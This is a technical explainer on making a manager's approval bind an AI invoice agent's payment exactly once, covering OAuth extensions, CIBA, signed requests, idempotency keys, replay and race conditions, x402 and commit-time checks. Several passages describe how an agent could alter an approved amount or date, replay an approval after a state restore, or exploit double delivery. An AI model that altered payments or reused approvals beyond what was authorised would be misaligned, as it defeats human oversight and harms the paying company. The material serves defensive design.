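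Another law firm, Ashurst, asks whether a company that operates a payment agent would need a license as a payment initiation service, which starts payments from customers' bank accounts. If so, the new regulation would forbid the company to modify "the amount, the payee or any other feature of the transaction." This prohibition is broader than dynamic linking and could cover a changed payment date or invoice reference.

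The law is less clear when a company's own agent changes the amount by mistake. The rule on altered payments refers to a third party, and the company's own software may not count as one. If the company denies authorizing the payment, the bank has to prove that the company did, and under the new text a valid authentication isn't necessarily enough. Osborne Clarke expects such disputes to depend on whether the user authorized the payee, amount and timing, and whether anyone can prove it. The bank's code covers only the payee and amount, so the company would need its own record of what the manager approved to show the timing.

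## Carrying an approval of one transaction through OAuth

A payment service can check a payment against the manager's approval only if the approval reaches it in a form it can verify. When one system collects the approval and another makes the payment, companies often connect the two with OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving a program limited access to a service without giving it a password. OAuth involves three programs. The client, here the software that runs the invoice agent, requests access. The authorization server asks the manager for approval and issues an access token. The resource server, here the payment service, accepts the token and makes the payment.

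### Why a "payments" scope is too broad

In ordinary OAuth, the client requests access with a scope, often a single word such as `payments`. If the manager approves, the client gets a token that works for any payment, because nothing in it describes the invoice she had in mind.

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, explain that a scope is good enough for reading someone's profile but can't express a transfer of 45 euros to a particular merchant. Their standard, RFC 9396, adds a parameter named `authorization_details`, which holds a list of JSON objects. For the invoice, the list has one object:

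```
[{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "locations": ["urn:example:payment-service"],
  "instructedAmount": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "1240.00"},
  "creditorName": "Müller GmbH",
  "creditorAccount": {"iban": "DE89370400440532013000"},
  "remittanceInformationUnstructured": "Invoice 20417"
}]
```

Every object needs a `type`, which identifies a format that the payment service's designers defined and determines which other fields the object may contain. The authorization server must refuse an object with an unknown type, an unknown field or a missing required field, so a misspelled "instructedAmount" causes an error instead of an approval without an amount.

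An object requests every combination of the values it lists, so one with two actions and two locations requests both actions at both locations. To pay two suppliers, the client should therefore send two objects. This also keeps each amount with its own account, which prevents the amounts from being swapped. A code that covers only a batch's total and payees would not detect such a swap.

A request can contain both a scope and `authorization_details`. The server has to show the manager both, but how it combines them depends on the service. An old `payments` scope left in the request could undo the restriction to one invoice. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that each service use only one of them.

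### Asking the manager on her own device

OAuth normally sends the person's browser to the authorization server. That doesn't suit an agent that processes invoices while the manager is in a meeting. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, define an alternative, known as CIBA, in which the client contacts the server directly:

1. The client sends a request to the authorization server. It proves its own identity and includes one hint about who should decide, such as the manager's email address.
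2. The server checks the request and immediately returns an identifier for it.
3. The server contacts the manager, usually on her phone, verifies her identity and asks for her decision.
4. Meanwhile the client waits for the result.
5. If she approves, the client receives an access token.

The client registers with the server to use one of three modes for receiving the result. In poll mode, the client repeatedly requests the result from the server. In ping mode, the server notifies the client when the manager has decided, and the client then collects the token. In push mode, the server sends the token directly, along with a signed hash of it so that the client can detect a substitution.

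Four values control the exchange:

| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `auth_req_id` | The identifier of the pending request. With poll and ping, the client exchanges it for a token, which works only once and only for the client that made the request |
| `binding_message` | An optional short text for both the device where the request started and the person's own device, so that the person can see that they belong together |
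| `expires_in` | The number of seconds before the `auth_req_id` expires |
| `interval` | The minimum number of seconds between two polls, or 5 if the server doesn't specify it |

In this reply, `expires_in` limits how long the manager has to decide, not how long her approval lasts. The specification's example allows 120 seconds, as does a sample response from Ping Identity, which makes authorization servers. The manager took 20 minutes on Monday, so she would have been too late. A client can ask for more time, but the server doesn't have to grant it.

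To guard against unwanted requests, a CIBA server can also require a secret code from the user before it sends anything to the phone. The client is not allowed to store the code, so the manager would have to enter it for each payment, which largely defeats the purpose of an agent that works unattended.

### One payment through both standards

CIBA by itself asks the manager to approve a scope. RFC 9396 allows `authorization_details` in CIBA requests, and Kodathala and colleagues credit this combination as an earlier design for approvals tied to an action's parameters. They consider an approval protective only if a compromised agent can't produce it and if it commits to exactly the action that runs. The manager's phone can satisfy the first condition. The second depends on what happens to the details on their way to the payment service:

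| Step | Who could alter the payment | What prevents or reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The client prepares the request | The agent | The manager, if the display is accurate and she reads it carefully |
| The client sends the request to the authorization server | Software between the two | An encrypted connection, or the client's signature on the request |
| The server asks the manager | Whoever controls the notification service | An app that fetches the details directly from the server |
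| The server returns the token | The client, or anyone else who handles the token | The server's signature, or a lookup at the server |
| The agent sends the payment with the token | The agent, or software that forwards the request | The payment service's comparison with the approved details |

In the browser version of OAuth, the transaction details pass through the browser, where the user can change them. Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest that the client either push the request to the server in advance and give the browser only a reference to it, or sign the request. A CIBA request goes directly to the server, but signing it still helps if the company's network decrypts and forwards traffic. The signature has to cover every parameter of the authentication request. Ping Identity's server, for example, rejects a signed request whose `binding_message` is outside the signed part.

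The client also has to check that the server processed the details. CIBA (Fernandez et al.) requires servers to ignore parameters they don't recognize. A server that supports CIBA but not RFC 9396 would therefore drop the whole `authorization_details` parameter, ask the manager to approve only the scope, and return an ordinary token. The client can detect this because RFC 9396 requires the server to return the granted details with the token. The payment service should reject a token without them.

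After approval, the server can put the transaction details in a signed token, or store them and return them when the payment service looks up the token. Either way, the agent can't change the approved amount. As with Microsoft's toolkit, however, the manager doesn't sign anything herself.

The token may expire before Wednesday. RFC 9396's sample token for a payment lasts one hour. The agent could submit the order on Monday with Wednesday as the payment date. The payment service would check the order immediately and store it, but would then have to protect the stored order from changes. Alternatively, the authorization server can give the client a refresh token to exchange for a new access token on Wednesday. The server issues the new token only if the manager's original approval covers the details requested. The payment service can then compare the order with the approved details right before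 it pays.

### Comparing the request with the token

If the payment service checks only that the token is genuine and current, a token for EUR 1,240.00 is no safer than one with the `payments` scope. The service also has to compare the approved details with the request it received. RFC 9396 calls for the two servers to enforce the approval together, but it doesn't define a general comparison, because the same field can mean different things in different services. For example, permission to write may include permission to read in one service but not in another.

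For the invoice, the rule can simply require the operation, amount, currency and account to match. RFC 9396 requires strings to be compared exactly, without converting them first, so amounts need a fixed number of decimals, as they do for hashing.

The approved details can also contain values that the client never sent. In one of the RFC's examples, the user chooses during approval which account to pay from, and the server adds that account to the token. The payment service should read the account from the token, not from the agent's request, because otherwise the agent could override the user's choice.

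A comparison covers only the fields in the approved object. The object for the invoice doesn't include a payment date, so the agent could move the payment to another week without causing a mismatch. The service's designers could add a date field or a digest of the complete payload. The digest would catch any change to the payload, while the readable fields would still show the manager what she is approving.

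Those fields are also a better basis for the approval screen than the `binding_message`. The CIBA specification's example message is the code `W4SCT`, which can link two screens but doesn't describe a payment. ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity scheme, requires the message as a statement of purpose when someone shares identity information. For a payment, such a statement would still be the client's description, so the authorization server should build the display from `authorization_details` and use the message only to link the two devices.

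### Signing the payment request

An `auth_req_id` works only once, but the access token it produces may work repeatedly until it expires. The RFC's sample response includes a refresh token, which can be used to get another access token. Every repeat of the EUR 1,240.00 payment would match the approved details, so the payment service also needs to record which approvals have been used.

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. A sender-constrained token works only with a secret key that the client holds. With DPoP (RFC 9449), for example, the client signs a proof for each request. The proof covers the type of request, the address it goes to and a hash of the token, but not the request's body, which contains the amount and account. Mutual TLS ties the token to the client's certificate and protects the connection, but a company gateway that ends that connection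 and forwards the request can still change the body.

HTTP message signatures (RFC 9421) can protect the body when the client combines them with a content digest (RFC 9530). HTTP is the protocol that carries the request. The client hashes the body, puts the result in a header named `Content-Digest`, and signs that header along with other parts of the request:

```
POST /payments HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer ...
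Content-Digest: sha-256=:...:
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@target-uri" "authorization"
  "content-digest");created=1796803200;keyid="invoice-client"
Signature: sig1=:...:
```

The line break inside `Signature-Input` is only for display, and the dots stand for long values. The payment service then does the following:

1. It hashes the body it received and compares the result with `Content-Digest`.
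2. It verifies the signature with the client's public key and checks that the signature covers `content-digest`. The client chooses which parts to sign, so the service must insist on this one.
3. It checks that the token belongs to the holder of that key.
4. It compares the amount, account and other fields in the body with the approved details.

The content digest covers the exact bytes of the body, so neither side needs a canonical form, but even reordered fields break the match.

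The fourth step remains necessary because the signature shows who sent the body, not whether the manager approved it. If the agent changes the amount to EUR 1,420.00 and its client signs the request, the signature is still valid. The comparison with the token already catches a changed amount or account, so the signature mainly protects fields missing from the approved details, such as the payment date. It also gives the payment service evidence of what the client sent.

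### Transaction tokens inside the payment service

The payment service may consist of several programs. One receives the request, another screens it for fraud and a third sends the order to the bank. If only the first compares the amount with the approval, a mistake in the second can still change the payment.

Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, propose a second kind of token for use between internal programs. The program that receives the request exchanges the access token for a short-lived transaction token with a unique identifier. This token can contain the operation's parameters, and a signature protects them from alteration as the token passes from program to program. The draft's example is an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares, with a token that lasts six minutes.

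The last program can compare its order with the amount in the token, but the draft doesn't specify how programs should make such decisions. A transaction token also doesn't prevent replay by itself. A program can store the identifiers it has seen and refuse repeats, although Tulshibagwale and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult when several copies of the program run without shared storage. The tokens are valid only within one group of systems that share security rules, so the payment service couldn't use one to prove the approval to an outside bank.

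A transaction token should last minutes at most, so it can't cover the invoice's two-day wait, and the scheduled payment gets a new token when it starts on Wednesday. If the amount in the queue has changed by then and the new token takes its amount from the queue, the signature will protect the wrong amount. The token service should take the amount from the stored approval instead.

Work on the *Transaction Tokens* draft is fairly advanced. The OAuth working group of the IETF, which publishes internet standards such as RFC 9396, has reached consensus on it. According to the draft's status page, as of the July 30 revision, the group planned to submit it to the IETF's steering group in December 2026.

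### Letting the payment service describe the payment

With CIBA and RFC 9396, the agent's client writes the details that the manager approves. *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) has the payment service write them instead. The agent first sends its payment to the service. If the service requires a person's approval, it returns a signed challenge that describes the payment, which the agent can pass on but can't alter. The client takes the challenge to an authorization server, which obtains the approval and issues a token for that payment. The agent then sends the payment again with the token.

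This removes one chance for a mismatch, because the manager approves the payment as the payment service interpreted it. The agent can still request the wrong payment. Any description of the payment on the manager's screen has to come from the challenge or other authenticated information, not from the agent's own unprotected description.

The draft also fills several of the gaps in RFC 9396. The authorization server may narrow the approved details but not broaden them. The payment service must compare the operation with those details and check that the token belongs to the same challenge. Rosomakho and colleagues recommend single-use tokens for operations that are high-impact or would have a further effect if repeated. For high-impact operations, they also recommend sender-constrained tokens.

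The draft's payment example identifies the payee only as "Example Ltd", with no account number. If the account changed, a service that had copied the example exactly would have no approved account number to check against. A service can easily fix this by adding the account number itself, since the draft uses the same `authorization_details` format.

The proposal dates from June 2026 and is at an early stage. An IETF (2026) page for the OAuth group's July meeting lists slides on it, along with slides on using HTTP message signatures to prove possession of a token's key.

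### Other standards work on agents

The OAuth group has many competing proposals for agents. At a June 1 meeting, participants reviewed them by topic and discussed whether existing work on program identities could replace some of them, according to the minutes (IETF, 2026). A charter text on the group's IETF mailing list covers authorization for automated agents, including those that work across several organizations.

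Some of the drafts would help with the invoice payment:

- Raut (2026), in *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, extends transaction tokens to record both the agent and the person it acts for, and to preserve those identities when one agent hands work to another.
- Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, addresses the lack of a standard way for clients to learn which fields a type requires. The draft would let a client look this up, and a service could tell it when its details were insufficient.
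- Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, combine existing OAuth extensions and include evidence of the user's consent.

These drafts are individual proposals that may change or lapse, so a company building a payment system now should rely on the finished standards and use the drafts as design advice.

The OpenID Foundation, which published CIBA, set out an agenda for agent identity and authorization in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025). In June 2026 the foundation announced two working group drafts (OpenID Foundation, 2026). The first, AARP, covers requests that a company's rules allow only after someone approves them. In its example, an agent attempts a supplier payment above a limit and learns that it needs approval. After a manager approves, the system applies the company's rules again before letting the payment proceed. The second,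 COAZ, describes which permission checks a tool call needs, starting with MCP tools.

### Products that combine CIBA and RFC 9396

Companies can use the two finished standards together without waiting for the drafts. Auth0's *Asynchronous Authorization* describes a flow in which an agent's software sends a CIBA request with `authorization_details`, and the user sees a specific request, such as a payment of $50.00 to ExampleCorp. Auth0's *User Authorization with CIBA* explains that the phone app fetches these details from the server, using an identifier in the notification.

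Auth0's flow lets an agent developer leave out the details and get a more general approval. A company should make them mandatory for payments and have its payment service reject tokens that lack them.

Truora's *Approval requests (Consent Gate)* describes a different use of the same standards. The requesting program composes a page from text, tables, images and an optional form, and sends it as `authorization_details`. The manager's decision comes back with a checksum for detecting changes to what she agreed to. The page gives her more context than a one-line message, but the requesting program writes it. If the page only describes the invoice in prose, the payment service has no separate amount and account fields to compare with the payment. The company would have to include those fields in a machine-readable format and generate the page's text from the same values.

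## One approval, one execution

A repeated payment matches the manager's approval as well as the first one did, so the payment service has to record which approvals it has used. It also has to allow legitimate retries, because an agent that sends a payment and gets no answer can't tell whether the request or the reply got lost. Preventing replays and allowing retries require different mechanisms. With a nonce, the service can refuse an approval it has already used. An idempotency key is a label that the agent sends again with each retry, so the service can recognize the request and return the original result instead of paying again.

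### A payment whose reply gets lost

Suppose the service pays the EUR 1,240.00 on Wednesday at 09:00, but the connection breaks before the confirmation reaches the agent. A minute later the agent tries again:

| Nonce | Idempotency key | What the service does with the retry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Pays again | The supplier has EUR 2,480.00 |
| Yes | No | Refuses, because the approval is used up | One payment, but the agent doesn't know that it worked |
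| No | Yes | Returns the original confirmation | One payment, but the approval would still work with a different key |
| Yes | Yes | Returns the original confirmation | One payment, and the approval won't work with a different key |

A nonce alone can still allow a double payment. When the service refuses a reused nonce, the agent may think the payment failed and ask the manager for a new approval. If she agrees, the new approval has a new nonce, so the service pays the supplier again.

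A service that uses both an idempotency key and a nonce has to look up the key before it checks the nonce. Otherwise it refuses every retry as a replay, and the agent never gets its confirmation. The simplest solution is to keep one record with the approval's identifier, the digest, the status and the result. The identifier then also serves as the idempotency key.

### Using up an approval in one step

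The service must check that an approval is unused and mark it as used in a single operation. In a database, one conditional update can do this:

```
UPDATE approvals
SET    status = 'used', used_at = now()
WHERE  id = :approval_id
  AND  status = 'approved'
  AND  digest = :digest_of_payload_about_to_run
  AND  expires_at > now();
```

The database reports how many rows it changed. If it changed one, the service may pay. If it changed none, the service must not start a new payment, because the approval doesn't exist, doesn't match the payload, has expired or is no longer available. The service can then read the row to find out which applies, or to return the saved result of an earlier payment.

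Many programs instead read the status, check it and then write the new status. This works until two requests arrive together, for example because the agent retries while the service is still working on its original request:

| Step | Request A | Request B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads "approved" | |
| 2 | | Reads "approved" |
| 3 | Writes "used" | |
| 4 | | Writes "used" |
| 5 | Pays EUR 1,240.00 | |
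| 6 | | Pays EUR 1,240.00 |

With the conditional update, the database handles the two requests one after the other. Request B runs second, when the status is already "used", so it changes no rows and doesn't pay.

GCVE's *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition*, a list of published vulnerabilities, includes a July 2026 advisory about this mistake in better-auth, a login library. In the browser version of OAuth, after a person approves access, the client receives an authorization code and exchanges it for tokens. Each code should work only once. The library looked up the code and deleted it in separate steps, so two simultaneous requests could both find it and each receive its own set of tokens.

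The fixed version deletes the code and returns its contents in one operation. Only one request gets the contents, and any other gets an error. According to GCVE, the same find-then-delete pattern appeared in 20 other places in the codebase. The delete function threw away the number of rows it had deleted, so its callers couldn't detect that another request had already deleted the row. The release also fixed the most serious of those other cases.

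If the execution point receives signed approvals and has no approvals table, it can insert each approval's nonce into a table that accepts each value only once. When two requests have the same nonce, the database rejects one of the inserts.

### Crashes between the record and the payment

The conditional update covers only the service's own database. The transfer happens at the bank, and the service can crash between the two.

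If the service marks the approval as used and then crashes before paying, the supplier doesn't get paid and the approval no longer works. If it pays first and crashes before marking the approval, it may pay again after restarting. Marking first is better for payments, because a supplier will complain about a missing payment but may not mention an extra one. An action that does no harm when repeated, such as setting a supplier's phone number to a given value, can run before the service marks the approval.

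*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a language for writing rules about what an agent may do, with a monitor that checks each call before it runs. A reviewer can issue a permit for one exact call. The monitor uses up the permit before it starts the tool, and the permit stays used even if the tool fails. The paper proves that each permit leads to at most one execution. The proof assumes that the monitor handles one call at a time, which the software ensures with a lock.

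This rule makes sense because a reported failure doesn't prove that nothing happened. Shivakumar and colleagues also examined Dyad, an open-source app builder that restores a user's message allowance when a message fails. That is reasonable for a free chat message, but a payment reported as failed may have gone through, with only the reply lost. Restoring the approval would then allow a second transfer.

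Under the strict rule, however, the manager has to approve the payment again if the network fails before the order reaches the bank, even though nothing was wrong with her decision. A service can avoid this by treating a retry as part of the same execution, provided the bank can recognize the retry.

When the action changes only data in the database that holds the approvals, a neater solution is to make that change and mark the approval as used in one transaction, which the database applies either completely or not at all. If the service crashes while correcting a supplier's address, the database will then contain either the old address and an unused approval, or the new address and a used one.

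A bank transfer can't be part of that transaction, but the instruction to make it can. This arrangement is called an outbox:

1. In one transaction, the service marks the approval as used and writes the payment order to a table, the outbox.
2. A separate program reads the outbox and sends the order to the bank, with the approval's identifier as the idempotency key.
3. When the bank confirms the payment, the program marks the order as done.
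4. If the program crashes before step 3, it restarts and sends the same order with the same key. The bank recognizes the key and returns the original result.

The outbox keeps retrying so that the order doesn't get lost. Those retries would make duplicates more likely without the key, which keeps the bank from executing the order twice. If the bank doesn't accept keys, the program has to search the account's transactions for the payment before resending the order, and refer unclear cases to a person.

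One approval may cover several payments, such as a batch of 48 invoices. Each payment then needs its own key, which can combine the approval's identifier with the payment's position in the batch.

### The Idempotency-Key draft

Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, propose a standard way to send these keys. The client puts a unique value, preferably a long random one, in a header named `Idempotency-Key`. The server should respond as follows:

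| What arrives | What the server should do |
|---|---|
| A new key | Process the request |
| A known key, after the original request has finished | Return the original result, whether success or error |
| A known key, while the original request is still running | Return error 409 |
| A known key with a different payload | Return error 422 |
| No key, where the service requires one | Return error 400 |

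The server can recognize a different payload by storing a fingerprint of the original, such as a digest of some or all of its fields. The draft makes this optional, which is risky for payments. Suppose the agent pays EUR 1,240.00 and later sends a request for EUR 1,420.00 with the same key. A server without a fingerprint returns the confirmation of the original payment, and the agent may record that it paid EUR 1,420.00. A fingerprint that leaves out the amount has the same problem.

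Jena and Dalal also warn against easily guessed keys, because a client could use one to fetch another client's saved result. An approval identifier like "118" would be a poor key by itself. The identifier should be long and random, and the server should look up each key together with the sending client's identity.

The October 2025 revision expired in April 2026, so there is still no finished standard, but payment companies had introduced such keys long before. Stripe, Adyen and Worldpay use the header that the draft describes, and PayPal has the same mechanism under a different name.

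### How long Stripe keeps a key

In version 1 of its programming interface, the payment company Stripe saves the result of a request once execution has begun. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that a retry with the same key gets that saved result, even if it was a server error. If the retry's parameters differ from those of the original request, Stripe returns an error. It saves nothing when a request fails before execution, for example because of an invalid parameter, so the client can correct the request and try again.

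Stripe keeps each idempotency key for at least 24 hours and may then delete it. Reusing a deleted key starts a new operation. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* therefore tells developers to stop retrying 24 hours after the original request, even with a new key. If they still don't know the outcome, they should look up the payment in Stripe's records, and contact support if that doesn't settle the matter. Version 2 of Stripe's API has a 30-day window, and a retry within it can complete work that failed partway without repeating operations that succeeded.

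This matters when an approval lasts longer than the key. Suppose the manager's approval is valid for a week. The agent sends the payment on Wednesday at 09:00, loses the reply in an outage, and retries on Thursday at 10:00 with the same key. The approval is still valid, but 25 hours have passed and the provider may have deleted the key. If it has, and nobody has recorded that the approval was used, the supplier gets a second payment.

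The company's record of used approvals should therefore last at least as long as the approvals themselves. Even a record that lasts this long doesn't protect an outbox, because the program that sends the orders no longer checks the approval. That program has to store the time of its first attempt and stop retrying before the provider's key expires. Stripe recommends attaching a local identifier to each object the client creates. If the company uses the approval's identifier, staff can find the payment later without the key.

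### A new key for every retry

An idempotency key prevents a duplicate execution only if the retry uses the same key. If the key is one of the tool call's arguments, a language-model agent may generate a new value when it writes the call again. The provider then treats the two requests for EUR 1,240.00 as unrelated and executes both.

The same thing can happen when ordinary code generates the key. Stripe's libraries create keys automatically and reuse them for their own retries. But if the agent calls the payment tool again, or its program restarts, the library creates another key. Stripe tells developers to generate and save a key themselves when retries can span separate calls or restarts. Agents' retries often do, since frameworks such as LangGraph rerun a whole step when they resume.

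It's safer not to let the agent choose the key. If the payment service always uses the approval's identifier, a retry gets the same key even if the model rewrites the call.

### Restoring an earlier state

Agent frameworks save their state so that they can recover from crashes. When Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes, they also tried restoring a state from before an approved action had run. In five of the twelve rows, the runtime then executed the action a second time under the same approval:

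| Runtime | After restoring an earlier state |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, LangGraph, Google ADK, Agno, Pydantic AI | One approval executes twice |
| CrewAI approval hook, AutoGen code approval | The runtime asks again for every call |

All five runtimes record the use of an approval in the state of the run. Restoring the state from Wednesday at 08:55 erases the record of the 09:00 payment, so the approval looks unused again. Kodathala and colleagues attribute this to approvals that have no nonce or expiry of their own. OpenAI's toolkit rejected changed arguments, but it is among the five because a replay uses the same arguments. Restoring the state also defeats Agno 3.1.3's protection against simple replays.

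Asking again for every call, as CrewAI and AutoGen do, doesn't fully solve the problem either. After a restore, the manager might see a request for an invoice she approved that morning and assume the payment had failed.

The payment service should keep the record of used approvals, outside anything the agent's framework can restore. ASU keeps it in the gateway, which the agent can't reach. If a service executes the action itself, ASU can issue a short-lived signed token, and that service must then accept each token's identifier only once.

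If the payment service's database fails and the company restores it from Tuesday's backup, approvals used on Wednesday become valid again. Before the service resumes payments, someone should compare its records with the bank's. An idempotency key would also help, if the bank still has it.

### Signed token transfers and x402

Some agents pay with digital tokens on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. Kim, Britz and Knott (2020), in *ERC-3009*, describe a signed transfer, also known as EIP-3009, that has single use built in. The payer signs six values:

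| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `from` | The payer's address |
| `to` | The payee's address |
| `value` | The amount |
| `validAfter` | The time after which the transfer may run |
| `validBefore` | The time before which it must run |
| `nonce` | A random 32-byte value |

Anyone can submit the signed transfer to the token contract, the program on the blockchain that keeps the balances. The contract checks the time, the nonce and the signature, marks the nonce as used and moves the tokens. This all happens in one blockchain transaction, so if the transfer fails, the nonce remains unused. A company and its bank can't share a transaction in this way. An optional function lets the payer cancel a nonce before anyone uses it.

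Kim and colleagues chose random nonces over a counter because payments can arrive out of order. With a counter, payment 5 would fail if it arrived before payment 4, and two programs paying from the same account might both pick number 6. The proposal is still formally a draft, although the digital dollar USDC supports it.

x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for web services, uses these transfers. A web server replies to a request with its price, and the agent sends the request again with a signed transfer. Usually no person approves the individual payment. The server can ask a separate service, called a facilitator, to verify the transfer and later to submit it to the blockchain. The specification's example transfer is valid for 65 seconds.

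According to x402's *Exact Scheme*, verification checks that the nonce is unused. But the contract marks the nonce as used only at settlement, so several requests with the same transfer can pass verification before then. The contract still moves the tokens only once, so the seller bears the loss if its server delivers the service several times. In *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026) sent simultaneous requests to their own test shop through an official facilitator. In 3 of the 50 rounds, the shop delivered twice but received one payment.

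*Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) proves that a server can prevent this by claiming the payment's identifier, together with the item bought, in one step before delivering. The server must also keep that claim for longer than it would accept the payment. For the 65-second transfer, a few minutes would be enough. If the server deleted the claim after 30 seconds, the same transfer could buy the item again.

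The payer can also lose money when a reply is misleading. Ling and colleagues point out that a facilitator may stop waiting and report a failed payment while the blockchain is still processing it. If the agent then signs a new transfer with a new nonce, the contract accepts both transfers. An optional x402 extension adds a payment identifier so clients can retry without paying twice. Ambient's *Restart-safe x402 subscriptions in TypeScript*, documentation for a service that accepts such payments, tells developers to save the exact signed transfer before sending it and to keep general-purpose retry code away from paid requests.

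Once a saved transfer's 65-second validity window ends, the agent's software has to sign another. If a manager approved the payment, the software can calculate the nonce from the approval's identifier, since the contract accepts any unused 32-byte value as a nonce. Every transfer signed under that approval then has the same nonce, so the contract will execute only one of them.

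## Rechecking permission and conditions at the moment of execution

Suppose the supplier delivers the wrong goods on Tuesday and the finance manager withdraws her approval. On Wednesday the amount, account and digest are the same as on Monday, and no earlier payment has used up the approval. A service that checks only these things will pay. It will also pay the full EUR 1,240.00 if she leaves the approval in place but the supplier issues a credit note, because the payload doesn't contain the sum the company still owes. To stop these payments, the service has to recheck the approval and the facts it was based on when it pays.

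### Version checks with HTTP If-Match

A service can detect a changed record without comparing every field if the record gets a new version number with each change. HTTP has a mechanism for this. When a program fetches the invoice, the server can send an entity tag (ETag), which is a label for the current version. The program puts the label in an `If-Match` header when it later requests a change:

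```
PATCH /invoices/20417 HTTP/1.1
If-Match: "v7"

{"status": "release_for_payment"}
```

If a credit note has moved the invoice to version 8 in the meantime, the server refuses the request with error 412. The HTTP standard, RFC 9110, requires the server to make this comparison after its other checks and just before it acts. MDN's *HTTP conditional requests* says the usual purpose is to stop one person's edit from silently overwriting another's. When two people edit the same wiki page, the first to save succeeds and the second gets an error.

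The agent's software can't assume that every server does this. Thomson (2025) confirmed on the HTTP working group's mailing list that the requirement applies only to servers that choose to support `If-Match`. Other servers may ignore the header and make the change anyway. *HTTP Profile for Conditional Updates to Shared Resource State (Agentic State Transfer)* (Jurkovikj, 2026), a draft that may still change, proposes a stricter design in which servers refuse requests that lack the header.

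Jurkovikj's draft also requires a client whose request is refused to check the current state and reconsider the change before resending it. A refusal may include the current label, "v8", and an agent could otherwise resend its request with that label. The comparison would then succeed although nobody had looked at the credit note. For an approved payment, it is safer to take the version number from the approval record, which the agent can't edit.

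### Terraform's stale plans

Terraform, a tool for creating and changing cloud infrastructure, applies the same idea to a whole list of approved changes. One command saves a plan, someone reviews it, and a second command, `terraform apply`, carries it out. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, passing the saved plan to this command counts as approval, so Terraform does not prompt for confirmation, even if the plan deletes infrastructure.

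Terraform keeps a record of the infrastructure it manages, called the state. According to a reply in the forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, each saved version of the state has a serial number, which increases with each version, and a lineage, which identifies the series it belongs to. A saved plan contains both values from the state it was based on. Before applying the plan, Terraform fetches the latest state and rejects the plan if either value differs.

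Terraform's check for stale plans can block a harmless plan. The user who opened the thread had two workflows sharing one configuration. The first made no changes to the content of the state, yet Terraform rejected the second workflow's plan as stale. That is annoying, but making a new plan is usually much easier than restoring a database server that an outdated plan has deleted.

The comparison can also miss changes, because the serial number stays the same when an engineer alters a server by hand, outside Terraform. The serial number contains nothing about the reviewer either, so withdrawing approval has no effect unless someone stops the plan from running.

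### Checking and paying in one step

Comparing versions right before the payment still leaves a gap if the comparison and the payment are separate steps. The service reads version 7, the credit note arrives a few milliseconds later, and the service pays the old amount. Terraform avoids this kind of gap by locking its state while it works. HashiCorp warns that turning off the lock is dangerous if others might run commands at the same time.

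A payment service can do something similar with a database transaction. It locks the approval and the invoice, checks both, writes the payment order and releases the locks. If the manager tries to withdraw her approval during those few milliseconds, the database makes the withdrawal wait. Any withdrawal therefore takes effect either before the check, which then fails, or after the service has written the order.

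Every program that changes these records has to follow the same rule. Jurkovikj applies this rule to background jobs, administrator screens and data migrations. If the company imports credit notes through a program that doesn't update the invoice's version, the service will still find version 7 and pay.

For delayed work such as Wednesday's payment, Jurkovikj gives a server three options: make the change immediately and delay only its outside effects, reserve the version until the change happens, or compare the version again at that point. Comparing again on Wednesday is better here, because reserving the invoice for two days would keep out the credit note, which the company needs to know about. If the service uses an outbox, it should write the payment order shortly before sending it, because withdrawing it later may require sending the bank a cancellation.

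Santos-Grueiro compared two approaches on three test services, with four unauthorized actions on each. Rereading the records before acting let 9 of the 12 through, including all three where something changed after the check. Checking everything under the same lock as the write let none through. Both approaches allowed all 12 authorized actions.

### Commit-time authorization

In July 2026 Santos-Grueiro proposed a general rule for such checks, called commit-time authorization. An action may run only if at least one complete justification for it holds at the moment it takes effect. A justification has five parts:

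| Part | What it means for the invoice |
|---|---|
| A live grant | The manager has approved this payment and hasn't withdrawn the approval |
| Current premises | The invoice is still at version 7 |
| Finished dependencies | The fraud screening is complete |
| An exact binding | The operation, amount and account are the ones she approved |
| An eligible path | Nobody has canceled or replaced the agent's run |

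Only the grant and the binding are mandatory. The company decides which of the others matter for each type of action.

An action needs only one complete justification, so the manager's withdrawal doesn't stop a payment that the chief financial officer separately approved. A company that wants both people to agree has to make both approvals a condition of the payment.

The five parts must belong to the same approval. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with an agent that wants to change the status of a support ticket:

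| | Ticket version at approval | Still live? | Version still current? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | 7 | Yes | No, the ticket is now at version 8 |
| Approval 4 | 8 | No, the approver withdrew it | Yes |

Neither approval is good enough. The person who gave approval 3 hadn't seen version 8, and the person who gave approval 4 changed their mind. If a program checks separately for an approval that covers version 8 and an approval that hasn't been withdrawn, approval 4 meets the first condition and approval 3 meets the second, so the program makes the change anyway. This is the evidence pooling described earlier, and it can happen without anyone forging an approval.

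In Santos-Grueiro's design, every piece of evidence names the approval it was issued for, and the check rejects evidence that mixes different approvals. A proof checked in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, shows that every change accepted this way has a live approval given at the current version. The proof assumes that the services issue evidence honestly and never reuse an identifier, and that the policy requires a version. Santos-Grueiro found such mixing only in constructed cases, so it may be rare in practice. A simple system can also avoid it easily by storing the version number in the approval record.

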